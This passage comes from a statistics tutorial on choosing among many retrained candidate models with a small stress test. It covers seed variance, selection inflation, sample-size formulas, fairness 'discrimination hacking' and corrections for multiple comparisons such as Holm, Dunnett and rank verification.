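| BERT, smaller version | 1,725 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT, larger version | 1,725 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

The smaller BERT has a larger measured spread than the CIFAR-10 networks that trained for four passes, but almost none of it comes from real differences between the models. Retraining the larger BERT and keeping the best copy produces a better model. Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding failed runs, since Jordan describes its training as pathologically unstable, with accuracies that varied by more than 15 points. The high reliability may therefore be only weak evidence that the ranking near the top is correct.

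Jordan also found a pattern that can help a reader estimate the noise without item-by-item results. On ordinary data, the predictions of many retrained networks tend to be well calibrated as a group. For example, among the images that 30% to 40% of the networks label as cats, 30% to 40% are cats. For two-class problems, this implies that q is about equal to the error rate, so e² is about the error rate divided by 2n. This formula closely predicted the spread across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. But calibration often breaks down on unfamiliar inputs, so on a stress test it is safer to count q directly.

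The discussion so far covers test data from the same source as the training data. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet classifiers differed more on shifted data. Their true spread was 0.034 points on the standard validation set and 0.071 on a newer set collected to resemble it. It was 0.18 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings, and 0.26 on a set of sketches. Jordan estimates that a batch of 50 networks will typically contain two that truly differ by more than a point on the sketches.

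So the advice to ignore lucky seeds needs qualifying for stress tests. But these differences would be hard to find with a small stress set. With 500 items and q at 10%, as in the running example, a true spread of 0.26 points gives a reliability of only 0.06. The example's spread of 1 point is large compared with the spread on Jordan's shifted sets, but small compared with the spread on the pixelated images.

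A seed that is good on one stress test may be ordinary on another. Among the five ImageNet test sets, scores were most strongly related between the sketches and ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images. Scores on one of these sets explained 14% of the variance in scores on the other, compared with under 1% for every other pair. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlations between types of corruption either, although with 50 models they could easily have missed a weak one. A team that selects on blurred images therefore has little reason to expect the winner to do better on images from a new camera.

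### When the seed matters a great deal

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied Jordan's split-half check to a stricter test. For each image, a program tries to prove that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. The score is the share of images for which it finds a proof. Le and Cao trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They scored each copy on 100 images.

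The MNIST copies had almost identical ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. Their robustness on the first 50 inputs had a correlation of at least 96.6% with their robustness on the last 50 at every size of change tested, which implies a reliability of at least 0.98 for the full set of 100 inputs. This small test is enough because the copies differ so much in robustness, whereas 10,000 images were too few to rank Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

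On the Mars Frost data, the correlations ranged from 83.4% to 31.1%. Le and Cao conclude that choosing the most robust seed may not produce a model that does better on new data. They also object in principle to tuning the seed, because a gain from changing it gives little assurance that the model has learned the structure of the problem.

Their figures support a more optimistic view of picking the best copy. At the setting where the correlation between halves was lowest, at 0.311, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. That correlation implies a reliability of 0.47 for all 100 inputs, so the standard deviation of the copies' true scores would be about 4 points. The best of ten copies would then score about 9 points above the average, and more than 4 of those points would reflect a real difference. The correlation may be low mostly because each half has only 50 inputs,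 which give a noisy score.

With only ten copies, though, the correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so the data cannot show whether selection at this setting would help a lot or not at all. The MNIST ranking was more reliable, because the interval for even the lowest MNIST correlation starts at 0.86.

### Searching for the least discriminatory model

Whether the differences between candidates are real has legal consequences when the stress test measures discrimination. Under US law, a company may be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose, so it has a reason to train many models and look for the fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that such a search can, by accident or on purpose, find a model that looks fair only on the data at hand. They call this discrimination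 hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers repeat analyses until one is statistically significant.

In one study, researchers trained four types of model on data from Boston mortgage applications, using a method meant to reduce the gap between the shares of men and women who receive a positive decision. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the other types. Yet on one of the ten divisions its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that division could present the type with the largest average gap as the fairest.

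On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, but on one division it appeared to be by far the fairest, with a gap of 0.8 points. The four averages here ranged only from 8.1 to 9.2 points, and each test set had 200 people. Suppose 60 of them were women and a perfectly fair model approved 70% of both women and men. The measured gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, and its absolute size would average 5.6 points by chance alone. So even the average over ten divisions may not identify the least fair model type.

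Each split in these experiments changed the training data as well as the test data, whereas a choice among finished candidates compares them on the same test items. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census records and used the same test data each time. The network's overall performance stayed within about one point, while a measure of the difference in error rates between men and women ranged from roughly 6% to 9%.

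Ganesh and colleagues traced this variation to the order of the training data, which affected predictions for under-represented groups the most. The noise variance q/(2n) is larger for these groups because their predictions change more from one copy to the next, which raises q, and because they supply fewer test items, which lowers n. Because Ganesh and colleagues used a single test set and did not subtract this noise, their range does not show how much the copies would differ in fairness on new people.

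Black and colleagues recommend that companies measure fairness as carefully as accuracy, by repeating the measurement on several splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also want companies to record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, so that a regulator can see how many candidates the search covered.

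## Deciding how many stress items are needed

A team may use a stress set to show that one candidate is better than another, to pick a good candidate, or to keep the winner's score from being much too high. These goals require very different numbers of items. In the running example, 2,000 items are enough to pick a candidate that is on average 0.2 points worse than the best of the 20, but showing that one candidate is 1 point better than another takes nearly 8,000.

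### Telling two candidates apart

When two candidates answer the same n items, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about √(q/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The team also needs a good chance of passing that threshold when the difference is real, and the usual target is 80%. A measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the true difference, Δ, must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing z_α for 1.96 and z_β for 0.84:

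Δ = (z_α + z_β)√(q/n), so n = (z_α + z_β)² q/Δ²

The squared sum is 7.85. With q at 10%, this gives:

| True difference | Items for one comparison | Items for 19 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,700 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 14,800 |
| 0.5 points | 31,400 | 59,300 |

The last column is for a team that compares one candidate with each of the other 19. Its values use the simplest protection against false alarms, dividing the 5% error rate by 19, which raises z_α to 3.01.

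With 500 items, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. The true scores of the best two of the 20 candidates differ by just 0.46 points on average, and detecting a difference that small would take about 37,000 items.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked the formula on real language models. For three pairs of models that were 6 to 10 points apart, Kotawala calculated the number of questions needed and drew 1,000 random samples of that size. The test found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the target. Kotawala also applied the formula to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark of exam questions. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to detect reliably.

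Many online calculators are designed for models that answer different questions, and it is easy to make mistakes when adapting their output to shared questions. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The correct number of questions is 1,028, but multiplying the output of three common tools by one minus the correlation gives 515. This shortcut uses the variance of one score instead of the variance of the difference. A team that counts q directly avoids this error.

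To show that two candidates are about equally good, the team must choose a margin in advance and demonstrate that the true difference lies within it. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many items this takes for a model and a compressed copy of it. With a margin of 2 points on MMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions, it takes 2,164 items to have an 80% chance of success if the two are truly equal.

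That number is too low because the measured difference can fall outside the margin on either side, and the formula accounts for only one. The real chance of success is about 60%. An 80% chance requires 8.56q/m² items for a margin of m, or about 3,000 on MMLU. In the running example, showing that two equally good candidates are within 1 point of each other would take about 8,600 items.

### How often candidates disagree

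All these numbers are proportional to q, which varies widely. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested models that send customer messages in 12 languages to the right department. Three copies of the best model, trained from different seeds, scored about 96%, and any two gave different answers on only 2.7% of the 322 messages. If two models are each 96% accurate, at most 8% of items can be ones that only one model gets right, so high accuracy keeps q low. The copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Candidate-specific noise alone would give √(0.027/644), or 0.65 points, so there is no sign that any seed was better than the others.

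Singh measured the discordance rate in 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy. The median was 12%, and the middle half of the rates ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

Harder tests did not necessarily produce more disagreement. The median rate was 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which the original models scored lower. In a separate experiment, two versions of the same model, compressed in different ways, disagreed on 17.7% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although their accuracies were only 0.58 points apart.

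For a true difference of 1 point, a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detection, the measured rates imply:

| Models compared | Discordance rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Message classifiers with different seeds | 2.7% | 2,100 |
| Original and compressed model, GPQA | 4.8% | 3,800 |
| Original and compressed model, MMLU | 14% | 11,000 |
| Two compressed versions, GSM8K | 17.7% | 13,900 |

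None of these sets was built as a stress test for copies of one model, so a team should measure q on its own candidates, and a pilot is usually enough. If all 20 candidates answer 200 items and q is about 10%, the standard error of the estimated q is at most 1.5 percentage points.

A low q also makes a small test more informative. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods for answering questions about long videos, using 200 questions. In some comparisons, the two methods disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. At those rates, the smallest reliably detectable difference ranges from 3.1 to 5.4 points, so even there a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

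Subgroups need particular care because they contain fewer items. Khan and Kumar K S had about 26 messages per language. They calculate that if two systems disagreed on a quarter of these messages, a difference would have to be at least 34 points to be reliably detectable at the 1% level, so they do not rank systems within a language.

### Picking a good candidate

A team that has to deploy one of its candidates does not need to prove that the winner is the best. It needs the winner to be good, and the cost of a wrong choice is small if the candidates are nearly equal. Reliability is therefore a better guide than significance. Since e² is q/(2n), the number of items that gives a reliability of R is:

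n = (q/(2s²)) × R/(1 − R)

In the running example, q/(2s²) is 500. Average regret, the gap between the best candidate's true score and the winner's, is κs(1 − √R) under the same normal model as before:

| Items | Reliability | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.2 | 1.03 points |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.55 points |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.20 points |
| 4,500 | 0.9 | 0.10 points |

Picking a model at random would lose 1.87 points. Using 500 stress items to choose removes most of that loss, while going from 2,000 to 4,500 items reduces the loss by only another tenth of a point.

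If the true spread were 0.26 points, as Jordan found on sketches, a reliability of one half would take 7,400 items. With a spread that small, the ranking would also matter less, because a model chosen at random would score only about 0.5 points below the best.

*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a standard that suits this goal. It measures how far apart two models must be for a small subset of a benchmark to rank them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method of choosing the subset met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 500 randomly chosen questions, models 2 points apart were ranked correctly more than 90% of the time.

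Choosing questions carefully rather than at random helped mainly when the subset was very small. With about 250 or more questions, random sampling did about as well, so a team that cannot run all its stress items can draw a random sample of at least that size.

Ranking two candidates correctly takes far fewer items than detecting a statistically significant difference between them. In the running example, about 180 items are enough to put two candidates 2 points apart in the right order 80% of the time. Detecting the same difference at the 5% level takes 11 times as many.

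### A guarantee without knowing the spread

Calculating regret requires the true spread, but 20 scores give only a rough estimate of it. Bechhofer showed in 1954 how to choose the number of items without knowing the true spread. The team first chooses δ, the smallest difference it cares about. Differences below δ form the indifference zone, where the team does not mind which candidate it gets. The team then chooses a probability of correct selection, such as 90%, and collects enough items to pick the best candidate with at least that probability whenever that candidate leads all the others by at least δ.

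The hardest such case is one in which the other 19 candidates are all tied exactly δ behind, because each has the same chance of overtaking the best one by luck. The best candidate wins if the highest of the 19 noise terms exceeds its own by less than δ. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, that excess is below 3.30 on 90% of occasions. So δ must be 3.30e, which gives:

n = 3.30² × q/(2δ²)

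For a 95% probability, the 3.30 becomes 3.72. The running example then needs:

| Smallest difference that matters | Items for 90% | Items for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,360 | 1,730 |
| 1 point | 5,440 | 6,920 |

In the hardest case with a 1-point lead, 500 items would identify the best candidate only 23% of the time, and 2,000 items 56%.

Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, showed that a team can make a stronger claim from the same data without lowering the probability that it is correct. Whatever the true scores are, the winner is within δ of the best candidate at least 90% of the time. This covers the common case where several candidates are close to the top and picking the best one is unimportant. Fabian also questioned whether planning for the hardest case always suits the practical problem. If the candidates' true scores are spread out,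 as the running example assumes, most candidates are unlikely to outscore the best one on the test, so fewer items are enough.

### Keeping inflation small

If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's inflation is κe, or κ√(q/(2n)). To hold it to b, the team needs:

n = κ²q/(2b²)

For 20 candidates with q at 10%, limiting the inflation to 1 point takes about 1,700 items, and limiting it to half a point takes 7,000. If the true spread between candidates is 1 point, about 1,600 items are enough to limit the inflation to half a point. A team that does not know the spread can plan for 7,000 items, since any real differences between the candidates would lower the inflation further. With 7,000 items, a single score of 70% would still have a standard error of about 0.55 points.

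*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same inverse-square rule for public leaderboards. It estimates that the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, is 0.9 points too high. Halving that error would take about 2,000 problems if the leading models are truly tied. An error of this size matters because seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

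Two tests with the same number of items can have very different inflation. Xu and colleagues studied seven models on two customer-service benchmarks with 114 tasks each. They estimated inflation of 2.2 points on the retail tasks, where five models were too close to separate, and 0.2 points on the telecom tasks, where one model was clearly ahead.

### Rare failures

Some stress tests measure rare but serious failures, such as dangerous answers to medical questions. Strong candidates may then differ by only a few failures, and the winner may have none.

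A model that fails on 1% of items has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing 300 independent items. Passing all 300 is therefore fairly strong evidence that a single model chosen in advance has a failure rate below 1%. It is much weaker evidence if the model was chosen because it had the fewest failures of 20. If all 20 fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes every item is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or 63%.

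The chance that at least one of the 20 candidates gets a clean record is lower if they tend to fail on the same items, and it would be only 4.9% if they always failed together. The team seldom knows how much the failures overlap, so it is safer to divide the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. A model with a 1% failure rate must then have at most a 0.25% chance of a clean record, which takes about 600 items. Ruling out a failure rate of p for the cleanest of K candidates takes about ln(K/0.05)/p clean items. Increasing the number of candidates to 100 raises the requirement only to about 760 items, but ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 20 candidates takes about 6,000.

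The extra items also help the team choose the safer model. Suppose that one of the 20 candidates fails on 0.1% of items and the rest fail on 1%. With 300 items, the safer candidate passes every item 74% of the time, and an average of 0.93 of the other 19 models do too, so a model that passes every item is more likely to be one of the worse ones. With 600 items, the safer candidate passes every item only 55% of the time, but the average for the other 19 falls to 0.05, so a model that passes every item is probably the safer one.

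### When items count for less than one

A simple formula gives the information lost when items are related, such as questions made from the same template. For groups of m items, the effective number of items is n divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation, within a group, of the per-item differences between two candidates. Suppose the team wrote its 500 items by filling in each of 50 templates ten times, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 500 items are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.26. Writing more versions of the same 50 templates can never bring the total above the equivalent of 50/0.2 = 250 independent items, but adding new templates can.

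Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups, with an average of 859 questions each. The median correlation of 0.001 nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For two neighbouring models 6.6 points apart, the number needed rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from a few subjects.

Whether a team should make this correction depends on how it will use the model. A model's strength in one of those 14 subjects is an advantage if users will ask about exactly those subjects in the same proportions, but it may not carry over if the subjects stand in for many others. Similarly, 500 images from three unfamiliar cameras can show how a candidate does on those cameras, but they provide only three examples of what a new camera might do.

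Grouping does not always change the result much. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues resampled whole projects instead of single problems, the estimated inflation rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

When outputs are random, a team can either repeat items or add new ones. Suppose q is 10% and half of the variance in the per-item differences comes from prediction noise. Running every candidate five times on each of 500 items and averaging the results reduces the variance as much as running each candidate once on about 830 items. Unlimited repeats would be equivalent to 1,000 items. If runs are expensive and items are cheap, adding items is better because it averages out both the prediction noise and the chance variation in which items were chosen. Repeats make sense when items are scarce, as they often are in stress tests.

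Adding stress items does not correct a faulty scoring rule. Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its output, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Spending the budget in stages

Running every candidate on every item wastes effort on candidates that have little chance of being chosen. A team can instead test all of them on a few items, drop the weakest, and test the rest on more.

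*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) used this approach to search more than 2,000 public language models from four families. It adapted sequential halving, which drops the lower half of the pool after each round. The adapted version gives all the surviving models the same questions and cuts each pool to 100 after the first round. With an average of 50 questions per model, it picked models whose true rank averaged between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. Spreading the same number of questions evenly across the models gave average ranks between 17 and 115.

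Other methods also save a lot of computing. The method in *On Speeding up Language Model Evaluation*, by Zhou et al. (2025), found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. It picks the next model and item to test as results come in, and predicts missing results from patterns in those it has. The method in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) combines similar predictions with confidence intervals for each model's accuracy. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* reports cutting costs to about a third by comparing models on shared questions and dropping them one at a time. Its method has stronger guarantees when the models are more alike, so it suits candidates from one pipeline.

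The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that how many test items can be saved depends on how hard the choice is. Most of the public models that Kahana and colleagues tested were poor or broken, so a few questions were enough to reject them. Twenty copies of one model are much closer in quality, so choosing among them will probably take more questions.

In the running example, testing 20 candidates on 500 items takes 10,000 runs. With the same number of runs, the team could test all 20 on 250 items, the best ten on another 250, and the best five on 500 more, which gives each of the five finalists 1,000 items. This would raise the average selection gain from 1.32 points to at most 1.52, the figure for testing all 20 on 1,000 items. The gain would be below 1.52 because the best candidate would rank in the bottom half after the first 250 items, and be dropped, about one time in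 ten.

This plan needs 1,000 labelled items. If the team has only 500, testing in stages can reduce the computing bill but cannot improve the choice. Stages save more when people grade each answer by hand, because eliminated candidates produce no more answers to grade.

A team that checks its results repeatedly must also allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. If it tests two equally good candidates after each fifth of the items and stops at the first difference beyond 1.96 standard errors, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods from clinical trials that raise the threshold to keep the total error rate at 5%. With five equally spaced checks, the threshold becomes 2.41 standard errors, and the team must plan for up to 23% more items, although it will often stop before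 using them. Kotawala found that allowing a check after every item roughly doubled the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro.

Arviv and colleagues also describe stopping once a score is precise enough. On a leaderboard of 206 models that interpret images and text, stopping when the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points cut evaluation by 80%. However, they did not correct for comparing many models at once, so a team using their method on 20 candidates would have to add that correction. Stopping when the leader looks far enough ahead also tends to inflate its score, because the lead is more likely to look large enough when the leader has been lucky. The team can add any items it saves by stopping early to the confirmation set.

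## Testing whether the leader beats the others

A team can show that its candidates differ without knowing whether the winner is better than the runner-up. In the running example, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.65 points on average, while the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard error of √(0.1/500), or 1.41 points. A significance test can help the team judge such a lead, but it has to account for the team choosing which candidates to compare after seeing the scores.

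### Why the ordinary test gives false alarms

Suppose a team decides, before seeing any scores, to test whether candidate A is better than candidate B. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires A to lead by at least 1.645 standard errors. If the two are equally good, A will reach that lead by luck 5% of the time. But if the team looks at the scores first and then tests whichever candidate is ahead, B can also pass by luck, and the false alarm rate doubles to 10%. An ordinary one-sided test of first against second is therefore invalid. A two-sided test, which requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, brings the rate for two candidates back to 5%.

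With more candidates, even the two-sided test gives too many false positives if the team compares the winner with any model other than the runner-up. If all 20 candidates in the running example were equally good, the winner would lead the last-placed candidate by more than 1.96 standard errors on 92% of stress sets. Few teams would make that comparison, but many compare the winner with the model they already use. If the old model were as good as the 20 new ones and disagreed with each of them on 10% of items, the test would show a significant improvement 21% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

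Medical researchers face the same problem when they develop an index that summarises a patient's other illnesses. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) considers choosing from 100 candidate indices when none is better than the existing one. Testing the chosen index as if it had been fixed in advance led to a false finding of superiority 30% of the time, rather than the nominal 2.5%.

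### Testing the winner against its closest rival

A two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up needs no further correction when the claim is only that the winner is truly the best of the candidates. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves this for many kinds of data. Its example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which 276 chose Donald Trump, 214 chose Ted Cruz and the rest chose among 11 other answers. A two-sided test of Trump against Cruz gives a p-value of 0.006, which is valid evidence that Trump was really ahead of everyone, even though the poll results determined which two names to compare.

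The number of candidates does not matter because the test is most likely to give a false alarm when two candidates are tied at the top and the others are far behind, which is in effect a choice between two. If more candidates are tied, the runner-up has probably been lucky too, so a large gap between first and second is less likely. With 20 equally good candidates, that gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors on only about 0.03% of stress sets.

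Hung and Fithian's proof covers only some patterns of correlation between scores. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, extended the result to any pattern, including when models are scored on the same test items, provided that the scores are roughly normal. The team must test the winner against the rival it leads by the fewest standard errors, which may not be the runner-up. Suppose the winner leads the second candidate by 2 points and they disagree on 4% of the 500 items. That lead is 2.24 standard errors, enough to pass the test. If the winner leads the third candidate by 2.4 points but they disagree on 12% of the items, the lead is only 1.55 standard errors, so the team cannot claim that the winner is the best. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) warns that even when measurements are independent, a noisy score further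 down the list can be harder to rule out than the runner-up's.

In the running example, the winner needs a lead of 1.96 × 1.41, or 2.8 points, which it has on only about 0.6% of stress sets. The test is valid, but 500 items are far too few to identify the best of 20 similar models.

### Correcting for a set of comparisons

A team that wants to make several claims, such as which models are better than which others, has to limit the chance that at least one claim is false. Hemerik calls this chance the familywise error rate in *Multiple Testing* (2026). In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in at least one pair in 19% of the simulated evaluations.

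The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It is valid however the comparisons are related, and it reduced the false alarm rate to 4.2% in the same simulation. Holm's method starts with the same threshold but relaxes it after each comparison that passes. With 19 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/19, the next smallest at most 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. Holm's method has the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences, so a team has little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

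For 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of 3.01 standard errors, or 4.3 points in the running example. For all 190 pairs of candidates, it requires 3.65 standard errors, or 5.2 points. The expected gap between the first and last candidates is 5.3 points, so a team that tests every pair will find a significant difference between even those two on only about half of stress sets.

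To claim that the winner beats particular rivals, the team should correct for all 190 pairs of candidates, even though the winner has only 19 rivals. The lower threshold for 19 comparisons is valid only if the team named the candidate before seeing the scores. Any of the 20 could have come first, so a team that always compares the winner with the other 19 is implicitly choosing among all 190 pairs. If all the candidates were equally good, the winner would lead at least one of the others by more than 4.3 points on 23% of stress sets.

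Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the same principle to a published table of nine language models. Only the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were of interest, but Chandrahas used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant, including a gap of 0.8 points between the top two models on 14,042 questions. All three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 calculated from the published accuracies. However, Chandrahas had only each model's total score, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. The item-by-item results might have shown that some of these gaps were real.

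Mandujano Reyes did have such results, for six models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a different but equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033, which is too small a margin to base a choice of model on.

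### Using the correlation between comparisons

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when the comparisons are related. The comparisons of A with B and A with C are related because a lucky score for A raises its margin over both. A test can account for this by estimating how large the biggest gap in the whole set would be by luck alone, and counting a gap as real only if it exceeds that.

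Tukey's range test does this for all pairs, assuming that the noise is independent and equally large for every candidate. With 20 equally good candidates, the gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeds 5.01 times the noise's standard deviation only 5% of the time, so the threshold in the running example is 5.0 points instead of 5.2.

Westfall and Young's method, often called maxT, finds the threshold from the data, so it also works when some candidates are more alike than others. In its bootstrap version, the team draws 500 items at random from the stress set, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 results for an item together. It recalculates the difference between every pair of candidates and measures how far each difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors. It records the largest movement, then repeats the process several thousand times. The threshold is the value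 that the largest movement exceeds in 5% of these rounds.

The permutation version uses the same shuffling as the earlier test for any difference, but records the largest gap instead of the variance. The shuffling treats all the candidates as interchangeable, so the bootstrap is safer for deciding which pairs differ. Either version saves little in the running example, where the candidates' noise is independent, but saves more when the pool contains near-copies, such as checkpoints from one training run.

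*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared corrections for multiple comparisons in simulations of small evaluations. One of the best was the Romano–Wolf method, which uses a bootstrap maximum and, like Holm's method, relaxes its threshold as comparisons pass. Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 items, because it is unstable with fewer. The number of comparisons can grow quickly. In Arawjo's example, eight models combined with five prompts make 40 options and 780 pairs. Bonferroni would then require a gap of 4.0 standard errors.

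Dunnett's method compares many candidates with one fixed baseline, such as the model that the team currently uses. It accounts for the fact that a baseline that scores low by chance makes every candidate look better. A team that decides in advance to test only for improvement over the baseline can use a one-sided test. For 20 candidates that each disagree with the baseline on 10% of items, Dunnett's threshold is 3.7 points, compared with 4.0 for a one-sided Bonferroni correction. The threshold applies to whichever candidate scores highest, because the method already allows for all 20 comparisons.

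### Finding which candidates could be the best

A team that cannot show that the winner is the best may still be able to rule out some of the others. Subset selection, which Gupta developed in the 1950s, keeps every candidate that scores within a set margin of the winner. In the running example, the margin must be 3.7 points for the list to contain the best candidate at least 95% of the time. This margin is the same multiple of the noise as in Bechhofer's calculation, because both methods guard against any of the 19 rivals overtaking the best candidate by luck.

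On average, the list would contain about 15 of the 20 candidates, because 500 items are too few to distinguish most of them. Seeing such a long list would stop a team from treating the top three as a special group. The list should shrink as the team adds items.

Hsu's comparisons with the best, from the 1980s, use the same distance and add a confidence interval for how far each candidate is from the best of the others. A team can use these intervals to drop candidates that are probably too far behind to matter. Hsu's method can also confirm the winner if it leads by more than 3.7 points, but Sood shows that the two-sided test against the closest rival is more powerful for this, since it requires a lead of only 2.8 points.

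The model confidence set, a method from economics, builds its list by testing whether all remaining candidates are equally good, dropping the worst if they are not, and repeating until it finds no significant difference. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) proposes another kind of list, designed for models that share test items and have strongly correlated scores. Unlike the simple cut-off, both methods can account for some pairs of candidates disagreeing more often than others.

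For the running example, the calculated thresholds are:

| Claim | Method | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The winner is the best of the 20 | Two-sided test against the closest rival | 2.8 |
| A candidate is not the best | Subset selection or Hsu's method | 3.7 behind the winner |
| A candidate improves on a fixed outside baseline | Dunnett, one-sided | 3.7 |
| A candidate named in advance differs from one of the other 19 | Bonferroni, or Holm's first step | 4.3 |
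| Any two candidates differ | Tukey or the bootstrap maximum | 5.0 |
| Any two candidates differ | Bonferroni, or Holm's first step | 5.2 |

Before looking at the scores, a team should decide which claim it needs. If it tries several methods and reports the one that gives a significant result, it introduces another kind of selection.

### Why the false discovery rate seldom fits

Many statistics packages offer the Benjamini–Hochberg method as an alternative to Holm's. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences a team reports. This suits a biologist who screens thousands of genes and can accept a few false leads.

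A team that deploys one model relies on one claim, and a low average error rate across many claims is little assurance that this one is right. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, easy comparisons also make the hard ones easier to pass. Suppose that a team compares a new model, named in advance, with 19 older ones, of which ten are obviously worse and nine are the close rivals that the team cares about. If the ten easy comparisons have the smallest p-values, the method allows the next smallest, which belongs to a close rival, to be as high as 11 × 0.05/19, or 0.029. Holm's method would require 0.05/9, or 0.0056.

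The false discovery rate is more useful earlier, such as when a team screens hundreds of checkpoints and plans to retest the promising ones.

### Why sibling models count as fewer tries

Testing more models makes it more likely that one scores well by luck, but only if the models' errors differ. Twenty exact copies would all get the same score, so picking the best of them would be the same as testing one. Models from the same pipeline are somewhere between exact copies and independent attempts.

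This matters when a team compares the winner with an outside model. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated its effect with a version of Dunnett's method. Their formula for the correlation between two candidates' leads over the outside model can be rewritten as:

correlation = 1 − (discordance between candidates) / (2 × discordance with the outside model)

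If the candidates disagree with each other on 10% of items and with the outside model on 10%, their comparisons with the outside model have a correlation of 0.5, as in the usual case of Dunnett's test, and the 20 candidates count as 12 or 13 independent tries. If they instead disagree with the outside model on 20% of items, which is plausible when it is a different kind of model, the correlation is 0.75 and they count as only about seven.

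Yang and Chen studied a harder problem, in which an outsider sees a published score but does not know how many variants the developer tested privately. They used 27 variants as a reference, and assumed a correlation of 0.5 between each variant's score and the outside model's. A single model would need to lead by 1.645 standard errors in a one-sided test. For the best of 27, Bonferroni raises this to 2.90. The correct threshold depends on how similar the variants are:

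| Correlation between variants' scores | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

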